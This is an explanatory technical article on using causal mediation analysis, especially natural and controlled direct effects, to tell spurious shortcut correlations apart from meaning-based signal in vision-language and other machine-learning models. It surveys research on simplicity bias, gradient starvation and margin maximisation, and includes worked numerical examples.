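# Using direct effects to separate spurious correlations from meaning-based signal in machine-learning models

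## Shortcuts, mediators and direct effects

A visual question answering model takes a picture and a question about it and returns an answer. Shown a photograph of green bananas and asked "What color are the bananas?", such a model may answer "yellow". Most bananas in pictures are yellow, so a model trained on many such pictures can guess the colour from the word "bananas" alone. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Counterfactual VQA*, note that such guesses can often be right. On the first version of VQA, a standard collection of questions about images, "tennis" was the right answer to about 40% of the questions about sport, and "yes" to nearly 90% of the questions that began "Do you see a".

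So the model has two routes to an answer, one through the combined meaning of the picture and the question, and the other through the question's wording. Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods, developed in epidemiology and statistics, for measuring how much of a cause's effect follows each route. A direct effect is the part that bypasses a chosen intermediate step.

The banana problem seen in the models of 2020 persists in newer ones. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary images with altered ones that contradict what people expect of the object, and recorded whether each wrong answer followed the expectation. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on the ordinary images and 46.7% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Both models date from 2025. The test was a stress test in which the prompts brought up the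 usual expectation before each question, so the figures probably overstate everyday error. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,698 questions about generated scenes such as a black banana or a wooden boat in a bathroom. The best closed model tested scored about 60%, and people scored 96.04%. Some of that gap may come from difficulty in reading strange pictures, so the paired design of Sun and colleagues gives stronger evidence.

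Both scores show that answers often fail to follow the picture, but neither measures the question's direct effect, which is how much the question changes the answer on its own. Defining that effect requires some terms.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that does not reflect how the task works and may fail on other data. For example, colour questions about bananas go together with the answer "yellow", although the task is to report the colour in the picture. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation, such as "if the question mentions bananas, answer yellow". A model trained on data containing the correlation may not learn the shortcut. A modality is one kind of input or one part of a prompt. The image and the question are two modalities, as are a piece of code and the input-output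 examples that accompany it.

Researchers use the terms in this field loosely. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) found people working on the same problem under all the names in that title, and also under "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. They define a correlation between the target and an input feature, even a perfect one, as spurious if whoever sets the task does not regard that feature as relevant to solving it in the intended way.

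Steinmann and colleagues use a running example of bird photographs that a model must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can do well by using the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird standing by a lake. They call this correlation world-induced, because waterbirds spend more time near water. If instead only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how the images were gathered. The yellowness of bananas looks mainly world-induced, so a larger and more representative sample of photographs would still contain it. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the purpose. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the model should rely on the background rather than the plumage.

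In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. On one reading of the bird example, the bird's characteristics are the confounder, since they determine both where it lives and which label it gets. Many machine-learning papers instead use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, in this case the water. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning. They add that shortcuts can arise without a confounder, for instance when a model predicts a variable from something further along the same causal chain.

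A shortcut does little visible harm until there is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a shift occurs when a model trained on photos of ripe bananas is used on a shop's photos of unripe ones.

The survey sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four families. Some look for signs in the model's performance, often assuming that models learn shortcuts early and easily. Others perturb the input, inspect explanations of the model's decisions, or use causal analysis. The survey groups mitigation methods by whether they act on the dataset, on the model, or at inference time. Measuring a direct effect combines two of the detection approaches, because it perturbs an input and relies on a causal account to choose the perturbation and interpret the result. Perturbation methods generally need such guidance, since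 someone with domain knowledge has to decide which changes should not affect the answer.

### Potential outcomes and the effects built from them

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to every variable it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, express this formally with an equation that computes each variable from its causes. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant and leaves the rest in place. For example, adding exclamation marks to a review is an intervention, whereas observing that excited reviews tend to be favourable is not.

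The smallest graph for mediation has three variables. The input X affects the output Y directly, along the arrow X → Y, and also through a mediator M, along X → M → Y. For a model that reads text, X can be the form of the input (its wording, layout and style), M its meaning, and Y the probability that the model gives a certain answer. Let 0 stand for a reference input and 1 for a changed one. Then M(x) is the value the mediator takes when someone sets the input to x, and Y(x, m) is the output when someone sets the input to x and the mediator to m. These are potential outcomes: they describe what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone performs it. The total effect compares the two inputs and lets everything downstream respond:

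TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

A direct effect makes the same comparison while the mediator "remains unchanged", and there is more than one way to read that phrase. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to a single chosen value m for every case:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

The natural direct effect leaves the mediator, case by case, at the value it had under the reference input:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

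Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the controlled version to work that Robins published in 1986. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, introduced the second version as the "pure direct effect", along with a total indirect effect. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the pure direct effect with a trial of an anti-smoking programme, asking what fraction of the programme's benefit for heart attacks does not come through blood pressure. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted the definition and changed "pure" to "natural".

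One of Pearl's examples is close in structure to the problem of form and meaning. In a dispute over sex discrimination in hiring, the court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently had the applicant's sex been different and everything else the same. That difference is the direct effect of sex on hiring. Sex may also affect hiring indirectly through the applicant's qualifications, which are the mediator, but the court is not judging that indirect effect.

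Another of his cases shows how the two kinds of direct effect can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when on a drug that causes headaches, and the drug works only when taken with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero for this patient, because it is calculated with aspirin held at the amount the patient takes without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who hopes to remove the headaches needs the natural effect, averaged over patients with their own aspirin habits.

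Indirect effects are harder to isolate. Holding the mediator constant shuts off the indirect path, but there is no variable on the direct arrow to hold constant. Subtraction offers one way round this. The total indirect effect is what remains of the total effect after the natural direct effect:

TIE = TE − NDE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the input at its reference value and moves only the mediator, to the value it would have taken under the changed input:

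NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

It has a partner too, the total direct effect, which changes the input while the mediator sits at its new value:

TDE = TE − NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)).

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads a product review and outputs the probability that it is favourable. Let x be the form of the review, with 0 for flat lower-case prose and 1 for capitals and exclamation marks. Let m be the meaning, with 0 for a complaint and 1 for praise. Suppose also that replacing the flat review with the excited one replaces a complaint with praise, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. The model's probabilities, which are invented, are as follows.

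| | Complaint (m = 0) | Praise (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat form (x = 0) | Y(0,0) = 0.20 | Y(0,1) = 0.60 |
| Excited form (x = 1) | Y(1,0) = 0.50 | Y(1,1) = 0.95 |

The ordinary data contain only flat complaints and excited praise. Separating the routes requires the other two cells, excited complaints and flat praise.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 0.95 − 0.20 | 0.75 |
| NDE | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 |
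| TIE | 0.95 − 0.50 | 0.45 |
| NIE | 0.60 − 0.20 | 0.40 |
| TDE | 0.95 − 0.60 | 0.35 |

The total effect splits in two ways: NDE + TIE = 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, and TDE + NIE = 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75. Adding the two "natural" effects gives only 0.70. The missing 0.05 is an interaction between form and meaning. Excited form adds 0.30 to the probability when the review is a complaint and 0.35 when it is praise, so the two changes together do slightly more than the sum of each alone:

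Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 0.05.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, treat this quantity as a separate component. It arises only when the mediator changes while the input is present, so it does not belong wholly to either route. It is part of the indirect effect in the first split and part of the direct effect in the second. If form and meaning did not interact, the two splits would coincide, and the natural direct effect would equal the controlled direct effect.

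In this example the NDE also equals the controlled effect at m = 0, but only because every flat review is a complaint. Suppose instead that one flat review in five were praise, and that nothing else influenced both meaning and output. The NDE would then be the average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often each meaning occurs under the reference form. Pearl derives this formula for such cases, and here it gives 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.31.

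An interaction of 0.05 is easy to ignore, but a larger one can overturn the conclusion. If recovery in the aspirin example is coded as 1 and happens only with drug and aspirin together, three cells of the table are 0 and the fourth is 1. The NDE and NIE are then both 0, although the TE is 1. Kawakami and Tian work through an equivalent case, then swap the reference so that the input changes from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. This swap changes the direct share of the total effect from 0% to 100%. In the review example, it changes the direct share from 40% to about 47%. A reported direct effect therefore means little without its reference input. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, point out that the two splits can be averaged when there is no reason to prefer either input as the reference. For the review example, the average is 0.325 direct and 0.425 indirect.

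Papers don't use the names of these effects consistently. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes "pure" from "total" versions of both natural effects. Its pure natural direct effect is the NDE above, and its total natural direct effect is the TDE. Bo and Hu (2026), in *MediPFN*, write the total effect as a natural indirect effect plus a natural direct effect. Their sum is correct, unlike the similar-looking one above that came to 0.70, because their formula for the indirect effect is the TIE. When results for an "NIE" differ between papers, the first thing to check is whether the formulas match.

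### Fixing the meaning

To measure a direct effect in a model, we hold the meaning fixed, vary the rest of the input, and see whether the output changes. In the example, the output rises from 0.20 for the flat complaint to 0.50 for the excited one, and this difference is the direct effect of form. The mediated signal is the effect that passes through the meaning. Calling a direct effect spurious requires a further judgement about the task. For example, Niu and colleagues observe that the words "what color" also affect the answer independently of the image, by narrowing it to colours, and nobody would want to remove that effect.

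Natural direct effects are in one respect easier to measure in models than in people. A natural direct effect depends on the outcome under one input when the mediator is held at the value it takes under another. Pearl notes that measuring this in people would mean testing the same group twice, treated and untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if the experimenter randomises only the exposure. The experimenter also has to hold the mediator at its earlier value during the second run and assume that the first run had no lasting effect. The second condition is usually easy to meet with a model, because its weights can be kept fixed and the first run does not influence the second unless the system keeps a memory between runs.

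The mediator is difficult to hold fixed. Analysts can measure blood pressure and aspirin intake, but datasets don't record the meaning of a review, and no labelled component of a neural network stores it. Analysts therefore assume a latent semantic mediator, an unobserved variable that stands for the meaning of the input. Richardson and Rotnitzky argue that an expression like Y(x, m) makes sense only if someone can describe a well-defined intervention that sets the mediator to m, and that in many settings nobody can.

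Researchers work around this with substitutes. One is a meaning-preserving edit, such as adding exclamation marks to a complaint, which changes the form of the input but is meant to leave the mediator unchanged. Another is a no-treatment baseline, a reference value that replaces an input or the mediator to represent its absence.

Image studies can at least control what the picture shows. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) recoloured objects by asking a vision-language model what colour each object is and drawing the new colour from the five answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows a model a blue strawberry and asks either what colour it is "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. Swapping one question for the other changes only a few words, but it greatly changes the meaning and gives a different correct answer, so it would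 be a mistake to count the resulting change in output as a direct effect.

Smaller errors of the same kind also bias the measurement, and they are harder to notice. Suppose an edit is meant to turn flat complaints into excited complaints, but readers would take one in ten of the edited texts as praise. If the model's output changes by 0.30 when the text remains a complaint and by 0.75 when it becomes praise, the measured change averages 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.345. The true direct effect is 0.30, and the extra 0.045 is mediated signal that the analyst has wrongly counted as a shortcut.

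## Why training favours routes that bypass the meaning

A model acquires a spurious direct effect when its training data contain an association between the label and something other than the meaning, and training leads the model to use that association. Different data can remove the association, but if training would then lead the model to use another convenient spurious feature, the learning procedure needs attention too.

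### How the association gets into the data

Some associations come from how the data are collected. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, the marks its scanner leaves on an image will predict severe disease. Others come from annotators' habits. When annotators have to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, and mostly do so by adding "not", that word alone predicts the label. The selection of examples can also create associations. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, count only 1,387 blond men among the 162,000 training photographs of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so gender helps to predict hair colour there. When benchmark problems recur in training data, their wording becomes associated with their published answers, which is a particular concern for code models.

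Sometimes one modality carries most of the signal. In multimodal intent detection, a model uses video, sound and a transcript to work out what a speaker wants. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that over 90% of the samples in two standard datasets need the text for a correct answer, alone or with another modality. Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the text, beat most multimodal models by about 9% on one dataset and 4% on the other. Training on such data does little to make a model use faces and voices. Relying on the text is not necessarily a shortcut, though, because what people say is usually a good guide to what they want.

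To show that a correlation in the training data causes a model to rely on it, an experimenter has to vary the correlation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, on a sample in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a random image with the disease ranks above a random image without it. The networks scored 79% on the original test images and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, on images with the correlation reversed. Repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training raised the score on the reversed images to 84%. This added no new images, so the original training set must already have contained enough information about the disease to reach that score.

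Methods for reducing shortcuts helped more when the misleading feature was more strongly associated with the label. On handwritten digits, where that feature was stroke thickness, they brought no substantial gain until thickness matched the label in more than 85% of cases. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points.

### Why even the best predictor uses the shortcut

A model can rely on a shortcut even when nothing is wrong with its training. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model receives two numbers. One is a noisy reading of the meaning, r = y + e₁, where the noise e₁ has variance 1. The other is a shortcut feature, s = y + e₂, where the noise e₂ has variance 0.25. Both noise terms are normally distributed and independent of each other and of the label.

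The best predictor picks whichever label is more probable given r and s. For a normal variable x with mean +1 or −1 and variance v, the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1 is 2x/v. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so the log odds are

2r/1 + 2s/0.25 = 2(r + 4s).

The optimal weights are therefore 1 for the meaning and 4 for the shortcut feature. When the true label is +1, the score r + 4s has mean 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. It is positive with probability Φ(5/√5), or about 98.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shortcut feature reverses, so that s = −y + e₂, the mean score drops to 1 − 4 = −3 and the accuracy drops to Φ(−3/√5), or about 9%.

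| Predictor | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy if the shortcut feature reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning alone (r) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shortcut feature alone (s) | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination (r + 4s) | 98.7% | 9.0% |

A model that ignored the shortcut feature would score almost 15 points lower on data like the training data. Changing s from −1 to +1 while r stays fixed raises the log odds by 16, whereas the same change in r raises them by 4. The best available predictor has this large direct effect, and training on a larger sample of the same kind would only make the estimates of the weights more precise.

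Each weight is the inverse of a noise variance, so the predictor relies more on the meaning when the meaning can be read with less noise. If the variance of e₁ were 0.01, the weights would be 100 and 4, and a reversal would do almost no harm. Many tasks are closer to this case. In CelebA, the hair colour in the photograph determines the label, so the best predictor does not need the person's gender. Networks trained on CelebA still use gender, which the calculation above cannot explain.

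### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that networks learn simple rules in preference to complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, one of the 50 coordinates separated the two classes at a single threshold, while each of the other 49 arranged the classes in five alternating bands, which takes four thresholds. Any one of the coordinates was enough to predict every label.

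They replaced some coordinates with random values, drawn independently of the label, to find out which ones a trained network used. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the network's score for ranking the classes to 0.5, which is chance, while randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.0. The result held even with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. They also stacked a handwritten 0 above a picture of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a picture of a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

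In a further experiment, the simple coordinate was less reliable and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every complex coordinate still allowed 100%. Networks trained on all the coordinates reached about 95% on test data and depended only on the simple one. With that coordinate removed, the same networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. In this case, the preference for the simple coordinate lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift.

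Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers constructed tasks like these, in which the features are obvious, because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer. It is still hard to say whether the meaning of a paragraph is more complex than its layout in any comparable sense. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) proposes measuring a feature's difficulty by the number of examples a model needs to learn it to a given accuracy. For language models, however, it assumes that shortcuts are easier than multi-step reasoning.

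*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). It varied the two independently and showed that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. The two may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label.

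### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes what a network learns first. The network could in principle learn the meaning later in training, and gradient starvation is one explanation for why it may not.

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f(x), the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−a)), where a = y·f(x) is the example's margin. The margin is positive when the model is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1/(1 + e^a), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5, a roughly 75-fold drop. If a shortcut brings most examples to a margin of 5, the model learns almost nothing more from them, even about their meaning.

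*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined it formally as a property of trained networks, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled in learning, in a network wide enough to behave as a linear function of its parameters. In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two interlocking groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical direction. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

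Their best-known test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence than it looks. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even the best possible model for the training data would use it, as in the two-feature calculation.

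CelebA isolates the effect better, because the hair is visible. The ordinary network scored 94.61% on average but 40.35% on the worst group, blond men. Penalising large outputs, which the theory predicts will stop one feature from suppressing the learning of another, raised the worst-group score to 83.24%. Tests on Colored MNIST suggest how the penalty works. The penalised network still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, and it also learned the shape.

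*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) draws a nearly opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. Once a model is confident about the ordinary examples, the few that contradict the shortcut supply most of the remaining gradient, and in capable models this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. The disagreement depends partly on whether the training data contains such exceptions. The demonstration with the shifted points had none, since a straight boundary fitted every point. CelebA does have exceptions, and the ordinary network still failed on blond men.

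### Margin maximisation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that exceptions to a shortcut may fail to correct a model because it can memorise them. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate equals the label exactly and stands for the meaning. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, and it is multiplied by 10 so that the model picks it up quickly. The other 298 are random noise.

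A model using only the meaning coordinate would make no errors on the training or test examples. The trained model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% of the exceptions.

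Training favours the shortcut because of how gradient descent selects among the many error-free models. For a linear model on data that a flat boundary can separate, training on cross-entropy moves towards the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the enlarged shortcut feature gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the meaning, so using the shortcut takes a smaller weight. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the exceptions, but each exception also has its own pattern of noise. Weights that match those patterns raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that using the shortcut and memorising the noise can take smaller weights overall than relying on the meaning. Their proof requires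 a large enough sample in which fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, enough noise coordinates and a large enough scale for the shortcut feature, but it does not require more parameters than examples.

Puli and colleagues then tried losses that discourage large margins, which removes the advantage of this solution. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 72.8% to as much as 82.8% on CelebA, and from 70.8% to as much as 80.5% on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, averaged over two runs each. Their ordinary CelebA baseline of 72.8% is far above the 40.35% that Pezeshki and colleagues report. The learning rate and weight decay may account for much of the gap, since changing only those two settings moved Puli and colleagues' figure by more than 20 points.

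They reject the two earlier explanations for their example. Both features are linear, so neither is simpler in the sense of Shah and colleagues, and simplicity bias alone does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty also works on the example, although an assumption behind its theory does not hold there.

Shah and colleagues found that networks learn a simple rule even when it gives a small margin, whereas Puli and colleagues blame training for favouring large margins. The two groups use the word differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from a data point to the boundary in the input space, but gradient descent enlarges the output relative to the size of the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a network can have a large margin in its hidden layers and a small one in the input space.

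### Greedy reliance on one modality

When a network takes several modalities as input, the competition can be between whole modalities. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the rest. They studied networks with one branch per modality and connections between the branches. To measure how much a branch used the other modality, they replaced the information arriving from that modality with its average over the training set and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the loss was 0.63 when they replaced the depth information reaching the colour branch, and 0.01 when they replaced the colour information reaching the depth branch.

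A control experiment supports the idea that differences between the modalities cause the imbalance. When both branches received identical inputs, the imbalance averaged about zero over many training runs. When the inputs differed, it averaged about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 on three datasets.

The harm varied between datasets. In one, each digit had a grey and a coloured image, and colour predicted the label in training but hardly at all in testing. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99.14% accuracy, while one trained on both reached 45.26%. Making the second network learn from the underused branch raised its accuracy to 91.01%. On three-dimensional objects seen from the front and back, ordinary training on both views reached 90.09%, slightly better than the best single view at 89.34%. Rebalancing added about one point.

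Wu and colleagues also found that stronger L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, made networks greedier, but Puli and colleagues found that combining a high learning rate with strong weight decay could reduce shortcut use. These results are compatible because the penalties and tasks differ, but they rule out general advice to regularise more.

Current multimodal models usually start from a language model that already predicts text well, so text has an advantage over images from the start. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) examined visual instruction tuning, the stage in which such a model learns to follow instructions about images. The study measured how much training raised the log probability of the target answers with and without the image. The two gains were nearly identical throughout. This suggests that the image's contribution hardly grew, though it doesn't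 prove that the model ignores the image, because learning the expected answer format would also raise both probabilities. In later training on human preferences, the text-only gain for preferred answers overtook the gain with the image.

*MaLoRA* (2025) attributes the dominance of text to the attention mechanism, so slow learning may not be the only obstacle. Each token has a vector called a key, which determines how much other tokens attend to it. The keys of image tokens lie outside the language model's usual range.

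Images can influence a model's answer more than text does. *Tri-PvP* (2026) gave models an image, a recording and a text that contradicted one another. In Gemma4 and Qwen2.5, the two models it examined most closely, one-sided answers most often followed the image under most conditions, whatever the order of the inputs. Audio generally had the least influence. Qwen2.5 also favoured whichever input came last before the question, which is a direct effect of position, not modality.

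### Shortcuts in reasoning and retrieval

Shortcuts can also replace a chain of reasoning. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, built a task from short assignments in scrambled order, such as a=+1; d=−c; b=−a; c=b. The intended method starts from a and works along the chain to find that b is −1, c is −1 and d is +1. However, the last variable can be identified without following the chain, because it appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. Here there are two, so d is +1. Repeating the clause b=−a leaves the right answer unchanged but raises the count to three, so the shortcut fails.

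Zhang and colleagues trained two transformer models, BERT and ALBERT, from random weights on chains of twelve variables. Both learned the last variable before almost all the others, which suggests that they were counting signs. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models the correct values of the first five variables, with or without the value of the last. Including the last value made the models worse at variables just beyond the first five, even though it gave them more information.

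When the models had to predict all twelve variables, they eventually seemed to replace the counting shortcut with a rule that worked for every variable, since accuracy on the last one rose, fell and then rose again with the others. Models with ordinary language pretraining seemed to avoid the shortcut, as did models whose attention the researchers had set up to link identical symbols and neighbouring ones. The shortcut is hard to explain by simplicity bias. Although the counting rule is short to state, every additional minus sign flips the answer, so the rule is not simple by the measure of Shah and colleagues.

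*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports a related shortcut in a retrieval task and a way to remove it. The transformer read a list such as "red circle, green triangle", then a list assigning an item to each shape, and had to name the item for a given colour. After training on text with up to eight objects, it was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. Interventions on its internal activations showed that it matched objects by their place in the list instead of by colour and shape.

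The researchers continued training with pictures in place of the first list, and then with a mixture of pictures and text, still using no more than eight objects. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the model now matched objects by content. The researchers suggest that pictures made the positional rule useless, because an object can appear anywhere in an image. Images also fill more token positions than short lists do, which could also explain the gain, so the researchers tested this separately by inserting meaningless tokens into the text. This raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5%, and training with both pictures and meaningless tokens gave 83.6%.

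Released models show the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the language model it was built on. The two models may differ in more than their exposure to images, so the small transformer is stronger evidence.

Language models trained on ordinary text can learn a shortcut based on form. Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech that recur within one subject area in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. Using synthetic training data, they found that OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters came to associate these patterns with subjects. The association lowered the models' performance on questions about entities and sometimes overrode the prompt's meaning.

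### Whether the bias lies in the network, the optimiser or the data

Researchers disagree about where these preferences come from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the view that they precede training. On this view, activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, make even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* likewise derives a bias for a ReLU network with one hidden layer but none for a linear network. Yet the model that Puli and colleagues study is linear and still relies on the shortcut. They attribute an earlier, more favourable result for linear models to the absence of noise coordinates, which a model needs to memorise the exceptions.

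Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of data determines whether a model learns a shortcut or a more complex rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, while a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits. After about 1,900 examples, the perfect rule gives the shorter description. More data can therefore lead a model to drop a simple shortcut, but it can also make a complex and unreliable cue worth learning. This account does not easily explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using a feature that was 95% accurate when they had enough data to learn a perfect one, though their datasets may still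 have been too small to favour the switch.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns are most frequent and have no separate bias towards simple ones. Simple patterns may be more frequent in nature or in the data people collect. Early in training, language models learn which words tend to follow which, and these word pairs are both simple and very common. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) found that repeating or rephrasing difficult examples makes transformers learn different features at more similar speeds, which fits either account. Shah and colleagues' results on synthetic datasets are harder to explain by frequency, because every example contained the simple feature and all the complex ones.

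## Choosing the causal graph and the effect to measure

Training can lead a model to use almost any feature that predicts the label, so an analyst has to decide, based on the task, which uses are legitimate. This requires naming the inputs, the mediator and the output, then deciding which paths between them the task allows. It makes sense to choose between controlled, natural and other effects only after these steps.

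### Naming the variables

Arithmetic word problems are a convenient first case because people agree on what they mean. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) divides each problem into its numbers, the operations the story describes, and the rest of the wording. In a story about a man who has 12 trees and plants 13 more, the numbers are 12 and 13, the operation is addition, and the man and his trees are part of the wording. The mediator is the correct result, 25, and the output is the model's answer.

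The numbers and operations should affect a model's answer only through the correct result, and the wording should not affect it at all. The numbers would have another effect if, for example, a model answered 200 because 200 often appears near 100 in its training text. To measure the direct effect of the numbers, Stolfo and colleagues replaced them with others that give the same result, such as 10 and 15, and recorded how often the answer changed. To measure the total effect, they drew new numbers without that restriction. For the wording, they substituted another story with the same operations. They could not change the operations alone, since a story about subtraction needs different words from one about addition.

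The tested models date from 2023 or earlier. Among those without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), larger models responded more to changes in the correct result, but they were not always steadier when that result stayed the same.

Unlike most mediators, the correct answer is easy to compute and hold fixed. But it is a coarse mediator, because a direct effect of the numbers may come from poor arithmetic rather than a learned association. For example, a model that adds 12 and 13 correctly but gets 10 plus 15 wrong shows a direct effect, since both sums are 25.

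### A direct path can be the right one

A direct effect can be a fault or something worth keeping, depending on the task. In Pearl's hiring example, the direct effect of sex is the discrimination the court is looking for. In another of his examples, the direct effect is worth keeping. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant, which varies with marital status and between societies. The direct effect is biological and stays the same across these groups, so it is the better guide to a new population.

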